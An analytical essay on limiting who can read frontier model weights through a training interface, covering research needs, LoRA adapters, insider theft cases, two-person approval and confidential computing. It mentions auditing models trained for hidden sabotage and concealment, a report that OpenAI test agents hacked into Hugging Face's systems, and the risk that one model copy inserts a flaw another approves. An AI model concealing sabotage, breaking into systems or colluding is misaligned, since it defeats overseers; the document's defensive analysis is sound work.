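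The finished model may still show signs of the poisoning. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a method that compares a trained model with the original on a list of tasks, looking for differences in their answers and next-token probabilities. The method requires the original model and is easier to use with records of how the trained one was made. A company with a training interface should have both. But changes from ordinary training are hard to distinguish from poisoning, and the method can miss poisoning in a task that isn't on the list.

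Tampering at an earlier stage is harder to find, because the original model may contain the fault too. Shenoy and colleagues measured this with two hidden behaviours. Their introspection adapter got the model to report a behaviour 22% to 26% of the time when they added it after training the adapter, but 8% to 10% of the time when it was in the original model from the start.

Auditors have had some success with finished models. In Anthropic's sabotage test, a person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteur models and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteur models to hide their behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues tried their adapter on a model that had been trained to exploit 52 flaws in an automatic scoring system and to conceal that aim. The model's answers disclosed 16 of the 52 behaviours with the adapter and 2 without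 it, but never the aim behind them. Anyone competent who sabotaged a model would also train it for concealment, so this result is probably the better guide to what a release audit would miss.

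## Research that still needs the weights, and what the restriction costs

Premise 2 is that if a company moves 450 of the 500 people who can read its weights to a training interface, they can still do most of their work through it. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has made the fullest attempt to sort that work by the access it needs. He thinks it plausible that most research and engineering inside AI companies, and perhaps nearly all of it, could be done without access to the weights of powerful models. This is one informed person's judgement, and he doesn't support it with a count of projects.

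### Sorting the work

Shlegeris thinks researchers can use an interface for most research on reinforcement-learning methods, the design of new training environments (tasks with automatic scoring), and studies of how training affects a model's personality. In this work, researchers change the data, the scoring or the loss, but not the architecture. Tinker's early users did this kind of work. At the launch, Thinking Machines reported that a Princeton group had trained theorem provers, a Stanford group had trained a model on chemistry problems, and a Berkeley group had run its own reinforcement-learning loop with several agents that used tools over many turns. Thinking Machines picked these examples to advertise its product, but they cover a wide range of methods.

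Other researchers have to run their own code on the weights but can use a model that is hardly worth stealing. Pre-training research consists mostly of experiments on small models, because full-size training runs cost so much. Someone inventing an optimizer needs to control how every weight changes, which Tinker doesn't allow, but can try the idea on a small model first. Performance engineers, who make training and inference run faster, can usually work with an early checkpoint of a large model, because speed depends mainly on the sizes of the matrices, which don't change during training. This arrangement protects the weights much better than the architecture, which these researchers would still learn.

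A company would have to decide which checkpoints are safe to hand out. It would be safer to hand out only small models and early checkpoints, and to restrict finished base models too. Shlegeris suggests that pre-trained models might not be very dangerous if most of a model's abilities come to depend on reinforcement learning, but a finished base model still takes an enormous amount of computing to produce, and a capable thief could do the later training. Researchers can also experiment freely on open-weight models, whose weights are already public.

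The remaining work is on the strongest model itself, and Shlegeris's main example is interpretability, the study of a model's internals. He is less sure about quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. The errors it introduces depend on the exact values of the weights, so researchers may need to test a method on the model the company plans to release.

Some independent evidence supports this sorting. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, examined 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers about the access they needed. Nearly three-quarters of the papers on alignment (making models behave as people want) involved fine-tuning. Many tests of models' abilities required only asking questions and reading the answers. Interpretability papers used model internals the most, and none of the 25 relied on an API alone.

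Bucknall and Trager studied what outside researchers needed from companies, so their sample can't show what share of a company's own work could be done through an interface. It does suggest that the restriction would affect some teams more than others. Interpretability made up 38% of the sample (25 of 66 papers), and a safety team with a similar mix of projects would need many more exceptions than the 10% Shlegeris uses as an illustrative figure for a whole company.

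Smaller models can't always replace the strongest one in research. Seven of the 12 interviewees mentioned abilities that appear only in larger models. One gave the example of telling a model that x and y stand for certain words, then using x and y in their place for the rest of the conversation. GPT-4 did this easily, while the open models of the time struggled. The researcher doubted the value of studying how a model does something it can't do well.

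Much published interpretability research has used weak models. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, surveyed 184 papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU. They thought the difficulty of running large models might be part of the reason, so the figure doesn't show that researchers were satisfied with weak ones.

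### Studying internals through an interface

For each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to the list. Interpretability researchers record these numbers, known as activations, or change them to see how the model's answers change. They may train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations to predict whether, for instance, the model is lying. They may also add a vector to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour. Tinker supports neither method because it doesn't return activations or let users alter them.

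Commenting on Shlegeris's post in October 2025, one reader guessed that a significant majority of interpretability work on the strongest models would be possible if researchers could save and add to the residual stream at just one layer. Another thought the field had largely moved from complicated edits to individual parts of the network to working with the residual stream. Neither cited a survey of the research.

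Limiting access to one layer in the middle of the network would also reduce leakage. Hasan and Vassilev's attack on inner layers works only if the attacker can choose the numbers entering a block and read the numbers leaving it. A researcher with access to only one middle layer can't isolate a block this way, because many non-linear layers separate that layer from both the prompt and the answer. The last layer would be a poor choice, because its activations and the model's scores together would reveal its weights exactly.

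The quantity of data is a bigger obstacle. The commenters gave the example of training a probe on a million activations, each a list of 10,000 numbers stored in two bytes apiece:

10⁶ × 10⁴ × 2 bytes = 20 gigabytes

A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features that people may be able to recognise, often needs at least 500 million activations:

5 × 10⁸ × 10⁴ × 2 bytes = 10 terabytes

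That is five times the size of a trillion-weight model at two bytes per weight. An output limit high enough for researchers to download this much would no longer protect the weights, because a compromised server could hide the entire model in the download. The activations and the programs that analyse them therefore have to stay on the company's servers.

One solution is to add a fixed command for each common method. A command that trained a probe on the server would need to return only about 10,000 numbers, or 20 kilobytes. As Bucknall and Trager noted, a researcher may be able to train a probe without seeing the activations. But the company would have to write a new command for each new method, and each one might leak something when combined with the existing commands, as happened with banks' security modules.

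The alternative is to let users submit their own operations for the server to run. nnsight, an open-source Python library, does this for open models hosted by a service called the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues described in 2024, the user writes an experiment in what looks like ordinary Python. The library records it as a graph of mathematical operations and sends the graph to the server. The server performs the operations at the chosen points as it runs the model, then returns only the values that the user marked for saving. In one example, the graph sets three neurons in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B to a high value, and the model produces "lie" instead of "truth".

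The graph restricts users to operations that the library recognises, which include all 217 basic ones in PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks. It also keeps one user's changes from affecting another's experiment. By contrast, Garçon, an internal Anthropic system from 2021, let researchers run any code on a remote model, so each researcher needed a separate copy, and all of them had read access in practice.

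nnsight protects its users from one another, but it was not designed to keep weights secret. The project's web page, *NNsight and NDIF*, lists access to model parameters as a feature. A company could remove that feature and still lose the weights, because nnsight also lets users set the input to a layer and read its output, which is enough to work out a linear layer's weights. The company would therefore have to control where in the network users can read and write, as well as which operations they can run.

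*nnsight* has since become more flexible. Version 0.8.4, released in November 2026, lets users use ordinary Python on any internal value, calculate gradients, and apply layers out of order, according to its package page. One setting sends the experiment to a remote model, though the remote service allows only approved Python modules. NDIF offers researchers free access and runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois.

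A participant in the 2025 discussion said nnsight's engineers saw little risk of malicious code because the permitted operations were so simple. But the participant cautioned that a system accepting users' operations has a much larger attack surface than one that accepts none, and that the added risk might not be worth it. This concern is more serious for a secret model, since the engineers were protecting a service whose weights anyone can download. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think it is technically feasible for companies to use their design for secret models, but they did not test it on one. A cautious company could offer a few fixed commands at one layer and leave other interpretability work to a small group with read access, working in the guarded rooms RAND describes or on servers with limited output.

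### Adapters compared with full training

Because Tinker trains only adapters, researchers need to know whether training an adapter works as well as training all the weights. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, compared the two on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. It tested adapter ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each case, which was about ten times higher for adapters than for full training. In supervised fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, adapters learned as quickly as full training and reached the same loss. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank 1 was enough to match full training.

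Their explanation is that reinforcement learning of this kind gives the model very little information. Each answer earns one reward, worth roughly one bit if the answer is simply right or wrong. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each:

10,000 × 32 × 1 bit = 320,000 bits

The rank-1 adapter for that model had about 3 million values, far more than it needed. Supervised training supplies much more information, at roughly one bit per token. A rank-32 adapter on the same model would have about 88 million values. If a network can store about two bits per value, as earlier research suggests, the adapter might fill up after about 175 million tokens. This is a rough estimate, and Thinking Machines says it can't yet predict accurately when adapters will fall behind.

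Adapters did worse in three situations. They learned less efficiently once a dataset exceeded their capacity. Large batches sometimes hurt them more than they hurt full training, and a higher rank didn't help. Adapters also did worse when the researchers attached them only to the attention layers, even with the same number of trainable parameters.

Thinking Machines sells a service that relies on adapters, so outside tests matter. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* reached the same result on a 4-billion-weight model with small datasets. *SRPO* (2026), which proposes a method for training models to reason, found that a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of full training's score on competition mathematics problems, a gap of about 1.6 percentage points. The paper also cites an earlier result in which adapters fell 13% behind after large-scale supervised training.

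*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that adapters trailed full training by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples, with each run repeated 10 to 20 times to reduce the effect of chance. That gap would matter for a model the company planned to release, but would rarely spoil an experiment comparing two training methods that both used adapters.

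*Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) challenges Thinking Machines' use of loss alone to judge its supervised experiments. It trained models to follow procedures over the course of a conversation. A rank-32 adapter, Tinker's default size, reached a lower loss than full training on conversations outside the training data (0.81 against 0.89), yet behaved worse. The paper suggests that the adapter learned the wording of the conversations without learning to keep track of the procedure. Thinking Machines could have missed a failure of this kind. The result comes from one type of task, but it is a good reason to check an adapter's behaviour before trusting it.

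Adapters and full fine-tuning can also change a model differently even when the resulting scores are similar. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures. In the reinforcement-learning runs compared in *What Broke & Why* (2026), the adapter moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did and left the first and last layers unchanged. According to *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026), developers of general-purpose models commonly use full fine-tuning for reinforcement learning. A safety researcher who used adapters to study how reinforcement learning changes a model might therefore reach conclusions that don't hold for the model the company releases.

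An internal interface could avoid this problem by offering full-weight training and keeping the results on the server, but the company would need more hardware. Thinking Machines estimates that full training usually takes about ten times as many chips as generating text from the same model, while adapter training takes only slightly more than generating text. It would make sense to use adapters for most experiments and full training where the difference matters.

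### Speed and computing costs

Sending data over the network takes little time. The training step described earlier, with a thousand answers of a thousand tokens each, uploads about 12 megabytes, which takes a tenth of a second on a one-gigabit link. Waiting for the server can take much longer. Thinking Machines' *Async and Futures* explained in 2025 that Tinker's machines work in cycles of about ten seconds, and that a request that arrives late misses the cycle. Thinking Machines says a badly written script can need three cycles for each training step, while a well-written one needs only one. At that rate, 1,000 steps would take 8.3 hours instead of 2.8, not counting the time to generate answers.

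A step with a small batch takes as long as one with a large batch, so small experiments don't avoid the wait. Responses also arrive more slowly when the service is busy, and custom losses that run on the user's machine add further delay. A company could reduce some of these delays by buying spare capacity, but it would lose part of the saving from sharing machines.

Sharing can save a great deal. Researchers with their own machines leave chips idle while their scripts score answers or wait for data, and a shared service can give that time to someone else. The machines also load the model once for everyone. Adapters reduce the arithmetic as well, because the server doesn't have to calculate gradients for the frozen weights. For a square matrix of width N and an adapter of rank R, Thinking Machines calculates the cost relative to full training as:

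(2N² + 6NR) / 3N² = 2/3 + 2R/N

With a width of 8,192 and a rank of 32, this is about 67%. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) says instead that adapters add computation in both training and inference. They add a little in inference if the server keeps them separate from the weights. In training, skipping some gradients should save more computation than the adapters add, except in parts of the calculation that the formula leaves out, such as the comparisons between tokens in long texts.

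Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured how long interpretability research takes through a remote service. They ran a standard experiment, which copies activations from one prompt into the model's processing of another, on models with 125 million to 66 billion weights. The service added a roughly constant delay regardless of model size. For models with 3 billion weights or more, it was faster than running the experiment locally. It also spared researchers the time needed to load the model, which grew with the model's size.

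The same tests showed why the analysis should run where the model is hosted. Petals, another remote system, sends activations to the user's machine for editing and waits for their return. It generated ordinary text about as fast as NDIF but was much slower at this experiment.

None of these measurements shows how much slower research would become at a company that switched to an interface. Anthropic's test of its workflows under extreme security might have provided a figure, but the company hasn't published one. Shlegeris didn't know whether an interface would use more computing power overall than direct access. He expects the question to matter more as AI systems take over research, because more labour will be available to make each experiment efficient, and a fixed set of commands leaves less room for such improvements.

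### Exceptions

An interface doesn't have to suit everyone to be useful, since each person who gives up read access removes one opportunity for theft. The invented numbers from the earlier example, with 500 researchers and no recruiter targeting the remaining readers, show how the risk changes with the number of exceptions:

| People who keep read access | Chance of insider theft in a year |
|---|---|
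| 50 | 7% |
| 100 | 11% |
| 250 | 23% |
| 500 | 39% |

The risk rises gradually with the number of exceptions, so a company that planned for 50 and ends up with 100 still keeps most of the benefit. It can also start with the teams whose work already fits the interface and add commands for the others later.

Temporary permissions help when researchers need the weights only occasionally. If all 500 researchers needed read access for two weeks a year, at different times, about 19 would have it on an average day, so there would be far fewer accounts worth stealing. Temporary permissions would do less to stop an insider who waited for his two weeks and then copied the files.

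The main worry about exceptions is that they tend to multiply when companies are racing one another. A team that asks for read access can point to a deadline and an experiment it can't run without the weights, while the security team can point only to a small increase in the chance of theft. A manager who fears falling behind a competitor will usually grant the access, and may do the same for the next team. A company that began with 50 exceptions and added five a month without removing any would have 230 after three years.

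There are no published data on how quickly exceptions grow at AI companies, so this argument rests on incentives. A fixed cap on the number of people who can read the weights, like RAND's, would force teams to compete for access, and expiry dates would make them justify it again. Both rules work only if managers enforce them under pressure. A better interface would reduce that pressure, because researchers who can run an experiment through it don't need to ask for the weights.

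## Recorded insider cases and the routes that stay open

Premise 5 is that the routes a training interface leaves open do not account for most of the risk. A rough test is to ask whether API-only access would have prevented each recorded case. Weights leaked in two cases, both times after the developer had given copies to outsiders. In the rest, employees took or allegedly took documents, files or recordings, and API-only access would probably have prevented none of these cases.

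### Weights that leaked after a company shared them

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta sent the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted them on the message board 4chan, and copies spread across the internet. At two bytes per weight, the largest model took up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

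In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model with 70 billion weights to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model and said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He also said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that lets a company recognise its own files, which may help to trace a leak but can't undo it.

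Both leaks would have been unlikely if Meta and Mistral had given these outsiders API access instead of the files. Restricting their own employees would have made no difference. The leaks support part of the argument for API-only access, that when enough people hold a copy, one of them may pass it on. They are weaker evidence about secret models, because someone who leaks a research release or an old model risks less, and may expect to do less harm, than an employee who steals a company's best model.

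### Employees who took something else

Linwei Ding's case is the best established, because it went to trial. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Between about May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat*, a lawyer's account of the trial, McConnell (2026) counts more than 1,000 unique files.

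The files described Google's AI chips, the network cards that link them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Ding told potential investors that he could build such a machine by copying and modifying Google's technology. The trade secrets that the Department of Justice lists do not include model weights, so a training interface would not have protected them. McConnell points out that Ding used ordinary credentials and approved tools. Prosecutors said in their 2024 indictment that he pasted material into a note-taking program on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them. This method works well for two thousand pages, but it would be very impractical for two terabytes of data.

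Google reported Ding to the authorities, and it did the same in another case that so far consists only of allegations. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* announced that a grand jury had indicted three engineers on charges of conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies. Prosecutors say some of the confidential data went to Iran.

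xAI's suit against Xuechen Li also consists of allegations. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, claimed that Li, one of its engineers, had copied confidential files about its Grok models from his work laptop to a personal system before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint mentions the suit alongside a similar dispute between Apple and OpenAI, and describes job-hopping as a common way for secrets to leak. If Li's files were documents and code, API-only access would not have kept them off his laptop. If they had included weights, it might have.

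Federal agents arrested OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan in October 2026, and he has pleaded not guilty to intercepting oral communications. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Prosecutors say the device was a $24 microcontroller and that Alfozan had asked a productivity tool where the company's leaders met, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026).

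At a bail hearing in November, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. A week earlier, prosecutors had said they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports both statements, along with his lawyer's prediction that most of the government's concerns will prove "illusory". The trial is due to start in January 2027. If the allegations are true, he used a microphone to gain access to discussions that a restriction on weights would not have protected.

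Premise 5 concerns only the weights, so thefts of documents do not refute it. But API-only access addresses a kind of loss that has yet to appear in these court cases. Insiders may prefer documents because they are easier to carry, or because companies already guard weights better. Insiders may also have stolen weights without anyone finding out.

### Why the lack of a known weight theft proves little

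None of these cases involves an employee copying the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) from a research machine. As of December 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* knew of no confirmed theft of weights by anyone. A simple calculation shows how much reassurance this provides. Suppose five companies each faced the same yearly chance r of a theft, for three years. That makes 15 company-years, and the chance of no thefts at all is (1 − r)¹⁵. It falls to 5% when:

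(1 − r)¹⁵ = 0.05, so r ≈ 18%

If every theft became public, a clean record would therefore be strong evidence against yearly rates above 18%. If only half became public, the same record would be strong evidence only against rates above about 36%. Both rates are far higher than any company would accept.

Thefts can take a long time to discover. Ding began uploading files in May 2022 and, according to the indictment, Google found out in December 2023. With a similar delay, a company whose weights were stolen in late 2025 might still not know.

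A company that discovers a theft may not disclose it. In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about GPT-4, but the public didn't learn of the breach until the New York Times reported it in July 2024. OpenAI said the intruder reached only channels open to the whole company, according to a Reuters report that NDTV carried in November 2026.

Whether outsiders notice a theft also depends on what the thief does with the weights. People noticed the LLaMA and Mistral leaks because someone posted the files publicly. A state that ran a stolen model on its own machines would give outsiders much less to notice. The record is therefore a better guide to how often careless or boastful thieves succeed than to how often the thieves who most worry security experts do.

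### What an interface does for design knowledge

A researcher with read access normally also has the code that defines the model's layers, but a training interface can hide that code from its users.

This secrecy achieves little if the same researcher can open the program somewhere else. According to the Reuters report, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company stored most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred some thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them.

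OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains neither the weights nor critical details of its models. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Another person said that in August 2026 OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to improving its security infrastructure.

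Outsiders have also reached the shared repository. The security firm Hacktron AI told Reuters that in July three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, then used those accounts to get into internal systems, including the repository. The attack shows how a stolen account can give an outsider an insider's access. If OpenAI's description is right, the researchers could read a lot of code there but could not copy a model. Keeping weights separate from the accounts most employees use every day helps protect the weights, even when it doesn't protect the code.

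*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's 2024 framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to run. It draws on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts, and lists 44 ways to steal such insights, in nine categories. Most also apply to weights. Six are new, including looking over someone's shoulder, drawing out secrets in conversation, and learning them from former employees.

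The experts were most concerned about people. They rated several methods as feasible even for an amateur with $1,000, including tricking employees and using exposed passwords, because these rely on the victim's mistakes. The ratings are judgements rather than counts of incidents. AI companies seem to share the concern. According to Mint, OpenAI's training sessions include a scenario where a spy befriends an employee at a playground, and staff learn to wipe their whiteboards in case a cleaner is working for someone else.

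A thief with the weights can run the model immediately, whereas a thief with a training method needs computing power, data and engineers to apply it. But the method can also improve every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a method that put a competitor 16 months ahead would be equivalent to quadrupling its computing power.

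Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge the job requires, so that few people hold a complete picture. A company would split its shared code repository by project and grant access to each part separately, and it would divide documents, chat channels and meetings the same way. At the level meant to stop insiders, it would also formally classify information, separate its networks and run a programme for detecting insider threats. Stopping the most capable states could take isolated buildings and limits on employees' travel and communication.

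Compartmentalising knowledge disrupts research more than compartmentalising weights, because researchers exchange ideas all day and rarely need to exchange model files. According to the Reuters report, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep an open research culture to attract staff and encourage new ideas. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that competition prevents AI leaders from giving up speed for security. A company can move most of its researchers to a training interface without restricting what they discuss, which makes API-only access easier to accept but leaves design knowledge highly exposed.

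Internal AI tools can undo the separation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access may show users material they have no permission to read. According to Reuters' account of a court filing, Alfozan allegedly asked an AI tool meant for employees which OpenAI officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. An assistant should therefore have no more access than the person using it.

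### Who can still read the weights

The fine-tuning API cannot exist unless some people keep read access to the weights. Some researchers also need that access for their experiments, such as studies of a model's internals.

| Group | Why they can read the weights | How a company could limit this |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who build and run the interface | Their software loads the weights and answers every command | Have them develop on an open model, and let reviewed code alone reach the real servers |
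| Cluster administrators | They control the machines and storage, and may be able to turn off the logs | Encrypt memory against them and keep the logs on machines they don't control |
| Pre-training staff | Their program creates the weights and saves the checkpoints | Give access only to the team on the current run, and end it when the run ends |
| Cloud partners | They own machines that hold the weights, and may run the model for customers | Keep the decryption keys with the developer |

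The engineers and administrators deserve attention out of proportion to their number. A researcher with read access can copy the weights, but an engineer who can change the server's software could add a hidden command that lets other people copy them, or could stop the server from recording the copying. The weights are worth little early in a pre-training run and a great deal at the end, so the company can tighten its controls on pre-training staff as the run progresses.

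Access by cloud partners' staff is harder to limit, because the developer doesn't hire or supervise them. OpenAI said in 2023 that it shared the weights of unreleased models with Microsoft. Once a second organisation holds the weights, their safety also depends on its employees. The same is true when a customer holds them, as in the Mistral leak.

These groups can change the result of the earlier worked example, in which a company cut its readers from 500 to 50 and its yearly risk of insider theft from 39% to 7%. Suppose the company had forgotten 100 administrators, engineers and partner staff who could read the weights all along, each with the same 0.1% yearly chance of stealing them. Then the true figures are:

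before: 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 45%

after: 1 − (0.999¹⁵⁰ × 0.99995⁴⁵⁰) ≈ 16%

The restriction still removes almost two-thirds of the risk, but the remaining risk is more than twice what the company believed. These numbers are invented, and there are no published figures for how many such people the leading companies have, so the size of this route is a guess. A company can find its own figure by listing every account, including its partners' accounts, that could read the weights by any means.

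### Approval by two people

Stricter controls are practical when only a small group has read access to the weights. Under two-person approval, no employee can read or copy the weights without a second employee's approval. The first employee files a request that states the purpose, the files and the time needed, and a second employee who understands the work reviews it. If the second employee approves, the system opens access for that purpose and closes it afterwards.

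Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to its weights, and its *Risk Report* of February 2026 describes the same kind of control. This is good evidence that a leading company can work under such a rule, but it doesn't show how many thefts the rule prevents.

The benefit of requiring a second person's approval depends on whether that person pays attention. If 50 readers each have a 0.1% chance of trying to steal the weights in a year, the chance of at least one theft is about 4.9%. If the approver recognises and refuses half of the dishonest requests, it falls to about 2.5%. If the approver accepts everything, it stays at 4.9%, unless the prospect of review deters some people from trying. With 500 readers, requests might arrive so often that approvers would accept them out of habit, which is one reason the rule suits a small group better.

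A patient insider can also wait for a genuine task and copy the files during approved access. Approval therefore works best when it covers a specific act, such as exporting a checkpoint, rather than a person's access for the next month. For the engineers behind the interface, approval should cover each change to the server's software. A second engineer should read the change, and the servers should run only code that both engineers have signed.

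A small group allows closer screening, which should also cover outside work. By early 2023, Ding was acting as chief executive of the company he was founding in China while still employed at Google. McConnell recommends watching for undisclosed outside business as well as unusual uploads.

### Encrypting memory against administrators

Companies commonly encrypt weights on disk, but a server ordinarily has to decrypt them into its memory before it can use them, and an administrator may be able to read them there. Confidential computing closes this gap with processors that keep the memory encrypted even from the people who run the machine. RAND recommended it for weights in 2024. It works in four steps:

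1. The processor starts the approved server software in a protected area of memory and calculates a hash of the software.
2. The processor signs the hash with a secret key built into the chip. The signed statement, called an attestation, shows which software is running and on what kind of chip.
3. A separate key service compares the hash with a list of approved versions. If it matches, the service sends the key that decrypts the weights to the protected area.
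4. The software decrypts the weights inside that area and uses them to answer commands.

If an administrator alters the software to copy the weights, the hash changes and the key service does not send the key. The same applies to a cloud partner's staff if the developer runs the key service. Control then shifts to whoever can add a version to the approved list, so it is natural to require two people to approve each addition. Confidential computing does not protect against a flaw in the approved software itself.

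Companies have started to build such systems. In June 2025 Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design for running models under confidential computing that protects the weights as well as users' data. In November 2025 Google announced Private AI Compute, a service meant to keep users' data hidden even from Google. Neither shows that the company protects its most capable model this way. Models are also harder to protect during training than when they are answering questions, because the weights and their updates move between thousands of chips and every connection needs protection.

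Physical access remains a weakness. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail. They placed equipment costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. They could also forge attestations for machines with Nvidia's AI chips. An attacker needs to open the server and control its operating system, so a remote administrator could not do this alone but might with a technician's help. A company still needs locks, cameras and a rule that nobody works on these machines unaccompanied.

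### AI agents as users of the interface

If AI agents run experiments under their researchers' accounts, a company with 500 researchers who each run ten agents has 5,000 agents with read access, in addition to the researchers. It would be safer to give each agent its own account on the training interface, limited to the models and commands its task requires.

Agents should adapt to API-only access more easily than people do. A researcher may resist an interface because it means rewriting familiar scripts. An agent can rewrite them quickly and tolerate a slow server. As agents take over more of the research, API-only access covers more of the work with less human effort. It also replaces controls that don't suit agents, such as checking an employee's finances every six months.

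In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into Hugging Face's systems, according to Reuters. They did not steal OpenAI's weights, but an agent that can break into another company might also break into the server behind a training interface. That is still harder than copying files it has permission to read.

AI agents that write or maintain the interface's software can also join the small group with power over the weights. A company could let these agents propose changes and test them on an open model, but require a person to approve each change before it reaches the real servers. A second copy of the same model would be a poor substitute for that person, because whatever led one copy to insert a flaw might lead the other to approve it.
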